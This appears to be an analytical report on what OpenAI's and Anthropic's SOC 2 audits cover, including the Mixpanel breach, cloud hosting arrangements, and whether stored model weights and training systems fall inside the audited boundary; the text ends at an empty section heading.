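In November 2025, an attacker stole data about OpenAI's users from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI relied on to study how people used the web interface of its API product. The attack began with a phishing text message and Mixpanel detected it on 8 November, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025). OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives the detection date as 9 November and adds that Mixpanel shared the stolen dataset with OpenAI on 25 November. OpenAI announced the breach the next day.

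The dataset included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. It contained no chats, API requests, passwords, API keys or payment details. On 19 December, OpenAI clarified that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the API website.

OpenAI wrote that the incident "was not a breach of OpenAI's systems", meaning that the attacker entered another company's computers. The breach could still have affected the system covered by the SOC 2 audit. The API Platform is in scope, and OpenAI describes the affected website as the front end of that product. OpenAI also says it removed Mixpanel "from our production services". The website, including the code that sent data to Mixpanel, was therefore probably inside the boundary, although someone could object that the API can answer requests without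 it.

Whether Mixpanel was a subservice organisation is less certain. The API evidently didn't need Mixpanel to run, since OpenAI removed the software and carried on. But the 2026 report covers privacy, and OpenAI had given Mixpanel customers' names and email addresses. If OpenAI had promised to protect that information wherever it went, it depended on Mixpanel's security to keep the promise, which would make Mixpanel a subservice organisation. Whether OpenAI named Mixpanel as one is unknown. If it did, OpenAI probably carved out Mixpanel's controls, because the inclusive method would have required Mixpanel to submit to OpenAI's audit.

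The breach falls within the period covered by the 2026 report, and OpenAI had to act to protect its users, so it was plausibly a system incident. Management had to disclose such an incident if it met either of the two conditions in the AICPA's guide.

On the first condition, the controls known to have failed were Mixpanel's. The best argument against OpenAI is about how it chose and supervised its suppliers. In the services agreement, OpenAI promises that its security team formally assesses every third party. After the breach, it announced wider reviews of its suppliers and stricter requirements for all of them. These changes are at most weak evidence that the old rules were inadequate, because a company may tighten adequate rules after an attack.

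The second condition, a significant failure to meet commitments, depends on what OpenAI had promised about account details and on what counts as significant. The stolen data could help someone write a convincing phishing email, but it didn't give access to any account. OpenAI also promises in the agreement to notify customers of personal data breaches, and it appears to have done so. Based on the public facts, OpenAI could reasonably have left the breach out of the 2026 report.

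The auditor's tests of how OpenAI assesses its vendors would be stronger evidence. One of the security criteria covers managing risks from vendors, and it applies whether or not Mixpanel was a subservice organisation. A customer with access to the 2026 report can read how the auditor tested the controls for this criterion and whether it found any exceptions, even if OpenAI did not list the breach as an incident.

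## Anthropic's reports on its commercial products

Anthropic publishes much less about its SOC 2 reports than OpenAI does. Its main public statement is a short help-centre article on certifications, which lists "SOC 2 Type I & Type II" alongside three other credentials: an ISO 27001 certificate for information security, an ISO 42001 certificate for AI management, and a configuration of its products for customers bound by HIPAA, the US law on health data. Anthropic has posted the same text on its privacy site.

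The article is about "our commercial products such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API". Claude for Work is Anthropic's Claude assistant for organisations. The two products are examples, so the article doesn't give a full list like the one OpenAI published in July 2026. Anthropic also doesn't say which credentials apply to which products. Readers will naturally assume that the SOC 2 reports cover both named products, and a Texas state document discussed below supports that.

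For the consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max), Anthropic refers readers to a separate page, but this doesn't mean the plans are audited separately. The business article doesn't specify whether the SOC 2 reports cover them. Anthropic treats its coding tool, Claude Code, as a consumer product when someone signs in with a consumer account, so the page that applies to Claude Code depends on the account.

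### Period, categories and auditor

The help article does not state the period covered, the trust services categories or the auditor. Readers who want more must request copies through Anthropic's compliance website, the Trust Center. *Security and data handling*, Anthropic's page for government security reviewers, also lists the SOC 2 report among the documents that reviewers must request there, along with a penetration testing summary and an overview of the company's security architecture.

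Readers therefore can't determine any of the three details from these pages, but a customer who obtains the report should find them in the auditor's opinion. The period matters because Anthropic releases products quickly, and the report may not cover its newest ones. The categories matter mainly because they may or may not include confidentiality, which could extend to model weights.

Anthropic's list of credentials doesn't include a SOC 3 report. This is weak evidence that it doesn't have one, because a company would have good reason to mention a report meant for general release.

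Vendors that sell advice about Claude confidently contradict each other about which categories Anthropic's report covers. Claude Implementation's *What Certifications Anthropic Holds* lists security, availability, confidentiality and processing integrity, but the same vendor's *Security Reference* (2026) omits processing integrity. Filipsson (2025) claims all five categories. All three pages include security, availability and confidentiality, but their agreement is weak evidence because these are common choices that anyone guessing would probably include. Only security is certain, because it is compulsory.

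### The Texas certification

The most informative public wording comes from the Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program, through which the state certifies cloud services. Anthropic's entry, the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), describes two services, Claude for Enterprise and the Claude Developer Platform (the API). Claude for Enterprise is "Hosted within Anthropic's SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment", and for the API, "All processing occurs within" the same environment.

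Anthropic probably wrote these descriptions itself. They fill a field limited to 200 words, which fits a form completed by the supplier. If so, the phrase is the company's own account of its audit. The certification doesn't show whether the state compared that account with the SOC 2 report.

The wording goes beyond the help article by tying a Type 2 examination to two named services and placing both in an environment. OpenAI's public list gives only product names. The sentence about the API is the stronger of the two because processing an API request means running a model on it, so the machines that run Claude for API customers must be in the production environment.

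The phrase doesn't establish that the auditor examined everything in that environment, which could contain more than the audited service needs. If Anthropic also runs consumer Claude there, for example, the auditor could have examined the shared servers but not the parts that only consumers use, and "assessed" would still be a fair description.

The certification does not mention systems outside production, so it is unknown whether the audit covered Anthropic's other environments. The word "production" slightly suggests that it did not, since a company whose audit covered its research systems would arguably have had no reason to use the word. METR's report gives this reading some support because it excludes non-production accounts from its boundary. The evidence is weak, however, because the descriptions are meant to tell Texas agencies where their data goes, and "production environment"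 is the ordinary answer to that question, whatever else the auditor examined.

A boundary around production would still include more than the servers that handle customer requests. New code reaches production through build and release pipelines, which METR's boundary included. Rules for all staff, such as background checks, would also apply to researchers, as they probably did in OpenAI's examination for late 2022.

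Some of Claude for Enterprise also runs outside Anthropic's hosting. The Texas description includes a desktop application and the command-line version of Claude Code, both of which run at least partly on the customer's own computers. Anthropic says that in the government version of the desktop application, the loop that drives the agent, the file tools and the web fetch tool all run on the user's device. "Hosted within" can therefore describe only the server side of the product. The auditor may have examined how Anthropic builds and distributes the application, but not how it behaves on a customer's laptop.

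According to the descriptions, customer data from Claude for Enterprise "is not used for model training", and Anthropic doesn't train on API prompts and outputs "by default", which implies that some API customers can agree to it. It is unknown whether the restricted report lists these promises among Anthropic's service commitments. If it does, the auditor had to consider the controls that keep customers' text out of training data. That would mean examining the point where data could leave production, but not necessarily the systems that would receive it.

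The certification runs from 9 April 2026 to 8 April 2029 and gives no SOC 2 period. Its three-year term is much longer than the six or twelve months that OpenAI's recent reports cover. An agency that relies on the description in 2028 will need a newer SOC 2 report to know whether the description is still accurate.

### Three cloud hosts

Anthropic runs Claude on other companies' clouds. In July 2026, it listed Google Cloud Platform, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure among its subprocessors, each as cloud infrastructure for "All Products". A copy of the list is held by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies.

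Anthropic has probably carved out all three cloud hosts in its SOC 2 report. METR carved out AWS and OpenAI carved out Azure, and including the hosts would require three of the world's largest cloud companies to open their controls to Anthropic's auditor. If Anthropic did the same, a customer who wanted evidence for the whole chain would have to read four reports, one from Anthropic and one from each host.

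Some smaller suppliers on the list could also matter to the audit. WorkOS handles single sign-on for Claude for Work and the Developer Platform, so a promise to restrict access could depend on its controls, which would make it a subservice organisation too. A subprocessor list can't confirm this, because it shows who handles data, not whose controls the company relies on to meet its commitments. METR, for instance, used an outside identity product and listed it only as software.

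Some of Anthropic's equipment may not fit the carve-out pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, the documentation for a service sold through Amazon, refers to the company's "primary cloud", without naming it, and to "any Anthropic-operated data center worldwide". An operator can rent space in someone else's building, so the second phrase doesn't show who is responsible for physical security. Where Anthropic is responsible, the auditor would have had to examine physical security directly.

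Anthropic also warns in this documentation that "subservices may move under the hood without notice", so a customer may learn of a significant move only when the next SOC 2 report comes out.

### Buying Claude through a cloud provider

A company can buy Claude from Anthropic directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Who operates the computers that run the model (a process called inference) is a better guide to which audit report covers the service than who bills the customer.

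Amazon sells Claude in two ways. AWS operates Amazon Bedrock and is its data processor, the party that handles data on the customer's behalf. AWS tells customers who need coverage under its audit reports, including SOC, to choose Bedrock. Anthropic operates the other service, Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* says this service processes data "outside the AWS boundary", and AWS excludes the service from its SOC and ISO reports. AWS's *Feature support* refers customers to Anthropic's Trust Center for compliance documents.

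Anthropic's SOC 2 report probably covers Claude Platform on AWS, because Anthropic runs the service on infrastructure it manages and applies the same data retention policy as on its direct API. This isn't certain, because the service uses a separate pool of computing capacity. Anthropic's HIPAA programme also isn't available there, although the company lists it among the credentials for its commercial products. A credential that Anthropic holds for its API therefore doesn't automatically apply everywhere customers can buy Claude.

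The sign-in arrangements for this service may also be outside both companies' audits. AWS provides the authentication layer and access control, while Anthropic runs everything behind them. AWS's exclusion applies to the service as a whole. If that includes the gateway, and Anthropic treats the gateway as Amazon's responsibility, both audits might have left it out. The public documents don't resolve this.

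Anthropic also operates Claude on Microsoft's platform, although customers pay through Azure. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* names Anthropic as the operator and data processor. Microsoft agrees and adds that Anthropic is responsible for the service level agreement. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers can choose hosting on Azure infrastructure or on Anthropic's own, but the Fable and Mythos models are available only on Anthropic's.

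For the Azure-hosted service, Anthropic stores retained prompts and answers on Azure, including content its safety systems have flagged for review, but keeps safety scores, identifiers and billing data on its own systems elsewhere. An examination of the service would therefore have to cover both sets of systems. The examination would fit most naturally in Anthropic's report, probably with Microsoft's controls carved out, but neither company states this.

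There is only weak evidence that Google operates Claude on Vertex AI, which would make Google's audit reports the ones to read. InfoQ (2026) quoted compliance wording under which "inference runs in your cloud tenant" (the customer's own section of a provider's cloud) on both Vertex AI and Bedrock. AWS operates Bedrock, so Google may likewise operate the service on Vertex AI. But such wording is not strong evidence of who operates a service, because Anthropic also writes that Claude runs "in your Azure environment" while operating the service there itself.

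| How the customer buys Claude | Who operates it | Whose SOC report covers it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| API, directly from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's | stated in the Texas certification |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS's | stated by AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | not AWS's; probably Anthropic's | exclusion stated by AWS; the rest inferred |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | probably Anthropic's | inferred |
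| Google Vertex AI | probably Google | probably Google's | weakly inferred |

### The ISO certificates and model development

An ISO 27001 or ISO 42001 certificate has a scope statement that limits what it covers. Anthropic keeps its certificates on the Trust Center, and the help article only names the standards. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has a public entry for the ISO 42001 certificate, dated 21 October 2025, but it describes the standard in general terms and omits the scope.

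Anthropic comes closest to naming model development in its January 2025 announcement of its ISO 42001 certificate. Anthropic (2025) wrote that its management system includes policies to ensure that AI systems "are designed, developed, and deployed" in an ethical, secure and accountable way. Anthropic's business is making models, so "developed" presumably includes them. OpenAI similarly describes its own ISO 42001 certificate as covering "AI products and models".

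An announcement does not define a certificate's scope, however, and ISO 42001 concerns how a company governs its AI work. A certificate that covered model development would show that Anthropic had policies, responsibilities and reviews for it, but not that anyone had tested who could log in to a training cluster. Anthropic's public pages don't indicate whether its ISO 27001 certificate covers model development, and it is unknown whether either certificate names it.

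Schellman Compliance, an accredited certification body, issued Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate. This is only weak evidence of who the SOC 2 auditor is, because a company can hire different firms for different standards.

### Exclusions in Anthropic's documentation

OpenAI stated that its Atlas browser was outside its SOC 2 reports. Anthropic's certifications article and its documentation for the cloud services above contain no comparable statement. Anthropic does state two limits that could be mistaken for such an exclusion.

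The Compliance API lets customers collect records of how their staff use Claude. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* lists several exclusions from a test version, including Claude Code on the web and sessions run through Bedrock, Vertex AI or Foundry. Despite the API's name, these exclusions limit only what customers can log, so an auditor could still have examined Claude Code on the web in full.

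It is unknown whether Anthropic's SOC 2 report covers Claude for Government. The product has its own boundary under FedRAMP, at the High level. According to Anthropic, the model endpoint is inside that boundary, and calls to the web search provider are the only traffic that leaves it. Sign-in and inference use separate addresses and work even if an agency blocks Anthropic's main websites. This suggests a system separate from the commercial production environment. Anthropic does offer the SOC 2 report to government reviewers as supporting material, but the report would be useful to them even if it covered only the commercial service.

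The table below compares what each company has disclosed about its SOC 2 reports. It does not show which company has better controls, because a company may have had a thorough audit without disclosing the details.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Product scope | A list of named business products, including the API Platform, ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex | Commercial products "such as" Claude for Work and the API; the Texas certification names Claude for Enterprise and the API |
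| Categories | Security, availability, confidentiality and privacy | Unknown, apart from security, which is compulsory |
| Period of the latest report | 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 | Unknown |
| Auditor | Unknown for 2025 and 2026; Insight Assurance for late 2022 | Unknown |
| Public summary | A SOC 3 report for late 2022, available as a reposted copy; an independent tracker lists a SOC 3 report without a period | None in the list of credentials |
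| Named exclusions | The Atlas browser, since retired | None known for SOC 2; AWS excludes Claude Platform on AWS from its own reports |

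## Whether stored model weights are inside the audited system

None of the scope lists, portal notices and certificates described so far mentions model weights. Whether weights are inside the audited system also depends on which copy is meant, because a company stores the same weights in several places.

Suppose a training cluster writes a model's weights to a one-terabyte file. The company keeps a copy in research storage, and a researcher loads that copy to run an evaluation. After deciding to release the model, the company copies the file to production storage, and the servers that answer API calls load it into memory. A cloud partner that also sells the model gets its own copy. The later copies are hard to avoid. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, OpenAI has argued that models are useful only if people can reach them online, and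 that this access exposes the models to attackers.

For each copy of the weights, a customer might ask whether the machine holding it is part of the audited system and, separately, whether the auditor had any reason to test how hard the file is to steal.

### What the companies say they do to protect weights

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) explains how the company secured its research supercomputers and names unreleased weights as the most important asset there. Staff request access through an internal service called AccessManager, which sends each request to the approvers specified by policy. Access to storage that holds weights needs approval from more than one person and expires after a set time unless renewed. OpenAI also blocks outgoing network traffic from the research environment unless the destination is on a short list. It keeps the details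 of its theft detection secret.

OpenAI did not commit to always applying every protection it listed for weights. It introduced the list with "These measures may include" and wrote that research sometimes requires exceptions, for which it adds compensating controls.

Anthropic published a comparable account, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It covers the ASL-3 Security Standard, which comes from the company's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The standard applies to models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Unlike SOC 2, it is specifically about weights and requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

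Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires after a set time. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computing environments where weights are stored. At one gigabit per second, copying the one-terabyte file would take a little over two hours. Copying it over 30 days would take only about three megabits per second, so catching a slow theft requires a very low limit or very good monitoring. Anthropic called these limits "preliminary" and expected to tighten them over time. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the announcement that accompanied the report, many of the other controls follow practices that security-conscious organisations already use.

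Most of these protections would fit an existing SOC 2 criterion. The last column below is an inference from the wording of the criteria, and neither company has said that its auditor tested these controls.

| Protection | OpenAI's research environment, June 2024 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Criterion it would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | More than one approver; access expires | Second approver, physical key, stated reason; access expires | CC6.1 and CC6.3 (access) |
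| Data leaving the environment | Only to listed destinations | Preliminary limits on bandwidth | CC6.7 (movement of information) |
| Changes to code | More than one approver before deployment | Extra reviews, signed changes, named owners | CC8.1 (change management) |
| Software on staff computers | Not described | Only approved programs run | CC6.8 (malicious software) |
| Testing by outsiders | Penetration test | Audits of control design, penetration tests, bug bounty | CC4.1 (evaluation of controls) |

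The ASL-3 standard does not aim to stop theft by state-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or by "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defines as people who have standing access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. Anthropic widened the insider exclusion on 14 May 2025, according to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Before then, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Two-party control applied to researchers with access to weights, but the standard therefore did not require Anthropic to be able to stop a determined one. The policy's third version, in force since February 2026, appears to be stricter. In the newsletter commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi interprets it as requiring protection against insiders.

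Both companies say outsiders have tested their defences. OpenAI wrote that a "leading third-party security consultancy" had run a penetration test on the research environment, but did not name the firm or give the results. Anthropic wrote that third parties had audited the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It also hires outside specialists to attack its systems.

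A Type 1 report is roughly an audit of the controls' design. The ASL-3 standard requires Anthropic to plan for audits, which should include a sampling-based audit of whether the controls work. That is closer to a Type 2 examination. Anthropic lists its SOC 2 Type 2 examination among the audits it has undergone, but it is unknown whether that auditor sampled any controls over weights.

Both accounts are now dated. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been working to improve the ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025, and its February 2026 Risk Report includes a section on model weight security. In a document on its partnerships with other countries, OpenAI lists "hardware-backed security, zero-trust architecture, and strong cryptographic safeguards" among the protections for its model deployments. Zero-trust means that a system checks every request, including those from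 inside the company's network.

### The six copies

A training run saves the model's weights at intervals, so the training cluster holds unfinished versions long before the company sells access to the model. The cluster is probably outside both companies' SOC 2 systems, since an API can answer requests without it, but there is little public evidence. A confidentiality commitment is the most likely way to bring the cluster into scope. The AICPA describes the confidentiality category as protecting information "from its collection or creation" through to its disposal. Under one of the category's points of focus, a company designates information as confidential when it receives or creates it, and weights are created on the training cluster. If management had designated weights as confidential, it would have to explain why the audited protection started only later. It could answer that the auditor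 examines one system, and that the weights enter that system only when the company copies them to production.

OpenAI's 2024 post is the best public evidence about research storage. OpenAI wrote, "We're exploring compliance regimes for our research environment", and called the protection of weights "a bespoke security problem". By then it had held an audit report on its API for more than a year. If that audit had covered the research environment, OpenAI would already have had a compliance regime there. The research storage was therefore probably outside OpenAI's audited system in June 2024, as were the training clusters in the same environment. OpenAI also wrote of "establishing" a framework, which suggests that it had none there, although it may have meant regimes in addition to SOC 2. The inference is weaker for the 2025 and 2026 reports, because OpenAI may have extended its audits since.

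An availability commitment could bring part of research storage into the audited system. Criterion A1.2 covers backups and recovery infrastructure. If a company planned to restore a damaged production copy of the weights from its research storage, the service would depend on that storage, and the auditor could reasonably test whether the restoration works. That test would provide little evidence about whether someone could steal the weights.

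Even if research storage is outside the system, the auditor has to look at its connection to production, because criterion CC6.6 requires protection against threats from outside the system's boundaries. A research account that can reach production storage would be such a threat, so the auditor could test the controls on that connection without examining the research environment.

The copy of the weights used in a researcher's evaluation job is the hardest to place inside or outside the audited system, because the job can be run in different ways. Anthropic (2025) explains in its Transparency Hub, a summary of its safety practices, that it runs internal evaluations "within our own infrastructure" while outside evaluators use the API. When an outside evaluator runs a job, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only questions and answers are sent. An internal job could work the same way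 or could load the weights onto research machines. In October 2024, Anthropic described non-binding plans to give researchers tools "without direct access to model weights", which would make loading weights onto research machines less common.

An evaluation could come into scope through change management. Criterion CC8.1 requires a company to test and approve changes to its infrastructure, data and software. On any ordinary reading, that includes replacing the model behind an API, so an evaluation before release is partly a test of a change. The auditor might look for records of the tests and the approval, which doesn't require examining the machine that held the weights. But for examinations that include confidentiality, the AICPA adds a point of focus to CC8.1 on protecting confidential information during development and testing. If management had designated the weights as confidential,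 the auditor would have a reason to examine the evaluation machine too.

The copy of the weights in production storage is almost certainly inside the system, because servers have to read it before they can answer a request. This copy also matters for commitments unrelated to secrecy. OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 reports cover availability, and a company that loses its only usable copy of the weights can't keep the service available. Under CC8.1 and CC7.1, the company must control changes and detect those that create vulnerabilities, so the auditor has reason to ask whether someone could alter or replace the file. These criteria help customers get the model they are paying for. However, stealing a copy of the file doesn't interrupt the service or change the model.

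rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog's cybersecurity analysis of the risk report, notes that Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. Fable 5 has broader classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests. If Anthropic's SOC 2 report covers the storage that serves Fable 5, it also covers a copy of Mythos 5's weights, which a thief could run without the classifiers.

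The evidence that model weights are inside the audited system is clearest for the copy in the memory of the servers that answer API calls. The Texas certification places all of Anthropic's API processing in its SOC 2-assessed production environment, and OpenAI lists its API Platform as in scope for SOC 2. Customers' requests pass through the same servers, so if a company promises to restrict access to customer data, its auditor would have reason to check who can log in to them.

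Encrypting stored files does little for this copy, because the server ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to use them. Its protection depends on who can reach the server, what software can run on it, and whether anyone notices unusual activity. The AICPA's points of focus, which are only illustrations, include access to data "during processing" under CC6.1 and "unauthorized actions of authorized personnel" under CC7.2, on detecting anomalies. Those personnel include the people whom the ASL-3 standard left out in May 2025.

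The cloud partner's copy of the weights probably belongs to the system of the company that operates the service, which is AWS for Amazon Bedrock and Anthropic for Claude on Microsoft Foundry.

Anthropic's supervision of its partners could still be part of its own audit. Criterion CC9.2 requires a company to assess and manage risks from vendors and business partners. For confidentiality, one point of focus is that the company obtains confidentiality commitments consistent with its own from those with access to confidential information. Anthropic says partners must implement security controls equivalent to its own, including multi-factor authentication, insider threat protections and approval for model deployments. An auditor could check whether Anthropic has such agreements and follows up on them, without examining the partners' machines.

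The confidentiality category may fit the partner's copy of the weights better than Anthropic's own. The AICPA considers information confidential if whoever holds it "is required to limit its access, use, and retention". The partner presumably has a contract that requires this, while Anthropic may owe no such duty to anyone over its own trade secret. But the AICPA's examples of confidential information include proprietary information intended only for a company's staff, so Anthropic's management could designate its own weights as confidential too.

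### Whether the audits deal with theft

The simplest argument that the audits help keep weights safe is that two of the six copies are very probably on machines the auditors examined, and many controls on a machine protect everything stored there. OpenAI's latest reports also cover confidentiality, and OpenAI called unreleased weights "core intellectual property" in 2024, so the weights would be an obvious choice to designate as confidential.

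For Anthropic, the best evidence is the role of SOC 2 in its safety policy. The older ASL-2 standard, which is meant to stop most opportunistic attackers, gives SOC 2 compliance as an example of external validation for the company's infrastructure. The ASL-3 standard lists SOC 2 among the frameworks that Anthropic should align with where appropriate. This suggests that Anthropic sees its SOC 2 examination as relevant to protecting weights. But a company can value an audit as a test of its general security, such as its login rules, even if the auditor examined nothing specific to weights.

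The commitments are the main reason to doubt that the auditors tested for theft of the weights. OpenAI's three known commitments, from late 2022, concern role-based access and the handling of customer data. A thief could copy the weights without taking customer data or interrupting the service, so OpenAI might still have met all three commitments, depending on how the thief got in. OpenAI would be most likely to have broken the commitment on role-based access, for example if the thief used an account that should never have had access to the weights.

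An incident at Anthropic's suppliers shows that a serious security failure need not break such commitments. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. Nobody took weights or reached customer data. On those facts, the contractors' access does not seem to have broken any promise to protect customer data.

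Anthropic's proposed framework for regulating advanced AI, published in June 2026, counts the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not it harms a customer (Anthropic, 2026). Under SOC 2, what counts as an incident depends on the company's commitments and requirements, so the same theft could be absent from Anthropic's SOC 2 report.

For model weights, what management designates as confidential matters more than whether the SOC 2 report covers the confidentiality category. The category adds only two criteria to the common ones. C1.1 covers identifying and maintaining confidential information, and C1.2 covers disposing of it. The criteria most relevant to theft are still the common ones on access and movement, which every SOC 2 report already includes. Adding the category changes the objective against which the auditor judges them. If management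 designates weights as confidential, the auditor has to consider whether the controls under CC6.7 are good enough to keep the weights from leaving. If it designates only customers' documents, the auditor can judge the same controls by how well they protect those documents.

Whether Anthropic's published safety policy creates service commitments is debatable. The AICPA accepts public statements as a source of service commitments, and the ASL-3 standard is a public statement about theft, but a company makes service commitments to its customers, and a safety policy is addressed to the public at large. Anthropic's newer documents are harder to treat as promises. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap gives "Preventing theft, sabotage and/or manipulation of our AI models" as its security aim, but Anthropic says in its current policy that roadmap goals "are not hard commitments". An auditor could reasonably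 leave these goals out unless management included them in its system requirements.

There is therefore strong reason to think that the served copies of the weights are inside the audited system, but little reason to think that anyone tested how hard they are to steal. A customer with access to either company's restricted report could check whether management lists weights as confidential information and whether any control under CC6.7 would detect a large file leaving the system.

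The table's label for each copy shows only whether that copy is inside the audited system. For all six places, it is unknown whether an auditor tested the copy's protection against theft.

| Where the copy is | OpenAI | Anthropic | Most relevant criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Outside in June 2024: inferred. Now: unknown | Unknown | CC6.1, CC6.3, C1.1 |
| Research storage | Outside in June 2024: inferred. Now: unknown | Unknown | CC6.6 for its connection to production; A1.2 if used for recovery |
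| Evaluation job | Unknown | Unknown | CC8.1, CC6.3, CC6.7 |
| Production storage | Inside: inferred | Inside: inferred | CC6.1, CC6.7, CC7.1, CC8.1, A1.2 |
| Memory of an API server | Inside: inferred | Inside: inferred, with support from the Texas certification | CC6.1, CC6.8, CC7.2 |
| Cloud partner's platform | Unknown | Outside on Amazon Bedrock, probably inside on Microsoft Foundry: inferred | CC9.2 |

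## Whether training and research systems are inside the audited system

Model weights are one output of research systems, which include training clusters, training data, experiment code, and researchers' accounts. An API can answer requests without these systems, so a boundary drawn around the API excludes them unless something brings them into scope. Customer data could bring them in if it passes from a product into training. So could company-wide controls, which apply to researchers as well as other employees, and the release of a new model into an audited product.

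Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly said whether its training clusters are inside its SOC 2 boundary. The closest statement is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It describes a security programme that protects "model weights, training data, and customer data" and is "supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations". The auditor may have examined the protection of all three, but the audit could also cover only the part of the programme that serves customers. OpenAI also lists penetration tests, vulnerability scans and ISO 27001 certification without specifying which assets they cover. The framework makes it somewhat more likely that OpenAI has extended its audits since June 2024, when it was still looking for a compliance regime for research.

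Anthropic discloses even less. Its Transparency Hub lists security safeguards "specifically tailored for AI model development" and, separately, independent assessments whose results are available on its Trust Center. Anthropic doesn't say whether the assessments cover those safeguards, so it is also unknown whether its clusters are inside the audited system.

### The promise not to train on customers' data

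OpenAI's enterprise privacy page tells business customers, under the heading "Our commitments", "We do not train our models on your data by default". Because the AICPA accepts public statements as a source of service commitments, OpenAI's management could not easily have left this one out of its system description. The auditor therefore very probably had to judge some controls against it, though this is an inference. OpenAI first made the promise for the API in March 2023, so it could not have been among the three commitments in the report for late 2022.

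A promise not to train on customer data without permission is hard to audit, because nobody can watch every training run for a year. It is more practical to control how data leaves production systems. OpenAI's API customers can opt in to sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, or their API inputs and outputs, for a whole organisation or a single project. A filter therefore probably copies only the text of customers who agreed. Working entirely on the production side, an auditor could sample the copies made during the year, compare each with the customer's setting on that date, and check who can edit the filter.

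A company could also check data before it enters training. Baker Tilly, an accounting firm, suggests controls that restrict AI models to approved datasets. If OpenAI kept its promise that way, the auditor would need to see the register of approved datasets and who can add to it, even if the research department ran the register. The auditor would still have little reason to inspect the cluster.

Neither check stops an employee who can read stored prompts from copying them by hand. OpenAI's *Your data*, a guide for API developers, says the logs OpenAI keeps to detect abuse may contain prompts and responses. The audit covers any access researchers have to those logs, whether or not it covers the machines they use for training.

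The filter also has to distinguish between kinds of user, because some users' text can legitimately be used for training. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as saying that the training data for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 included data from users who had opted in. If the software misclassified a business account as a consumer account that had opted in, it would break the promise even without an intruder or dishonest employee.

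### A fine-tuning job and a pre-training run

Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training that adapts a finished model to a narrower task. For example, an insurer might upload 5,000 claim letters to OpenAI's API, each paired with a good reply. OpenAI stores the file, loads a base model onto training machines, and adjusts the model until its replies resemble the examples. It then saves the adapted model for the insurer to use through the API.

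According to a policy quoted in the forum thread *Is the data I upload for fine-tuning used by OpenAI?*, OpenAI reserves a fine-tuned model for the customer who made it, doesn't use that model to train others, and keeps the uploaded data until the customer deletes the files. ConductAtlas recorded a clause to the same effect in July 2026.

Pre-training is the long first training run that produces a base model from a huge collection of text. OpenAI draws this text from the public internet, data partnerships, and information that researchers provide or generate, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

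| | Fine-tuning job for the insurer | Pre-training run for a new base model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The insurer's file | Web text, partners' data, researchers' material |
| Who starts it | The insurer, through the API | OpenAI's own staff |
| Effect on customers if it stops | They lose a service they bought | None on existing products |
| Promises at stake | Exclusive use, no training of other models, deletion of files | No business data unless the customer opted in |
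| Where the result goes | The insurer's private model | Research storage, until OpenAI decides on a release |
| Are the training machines inside the boundary? | Yes: inferred | Outside in June 2024: inferred. Now: unknown |

If the audited API Platform includes fine-tuning, the AICPA's definition of a boundary puts the training machines used for the insurer's fine-tuning job inside the system, because the job can't run without them. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether the audited platform includes fine-tuning, but fine-tuning is part of the API and handles customers' files.

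OpenAI may run customers' fine-tuning jobs on machines set aside for customers or on spare capacity in a research cluster. If it uses a research cluster, the cluster would be inside the boundary to the extent that fine-tuning needs it. The auditor would then have reason to check whether researchers can open the insurer's file and whether one customer's job can read another customer's data. OpenAI's preparation of pre-training runs on the same machines would still be outside the boundary.

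Fine-tuning is also becoming a less useful guide to the boundary. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI notified developers that it was closing self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before. According to an OpenAI email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027, and adapted models will work until OpenAI retires their base models. Customers could therefore run jobs throughout the SOC 2 period that ended on 30 June 2026. If the next report also covers twelve months, only about the first half of that period will include new jobs. New jobs are the clearest example of training inside OpenAI's boundary, and once they end, the auditor will have only stored files and existing models to examine.

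### Controls that apply to the whole company

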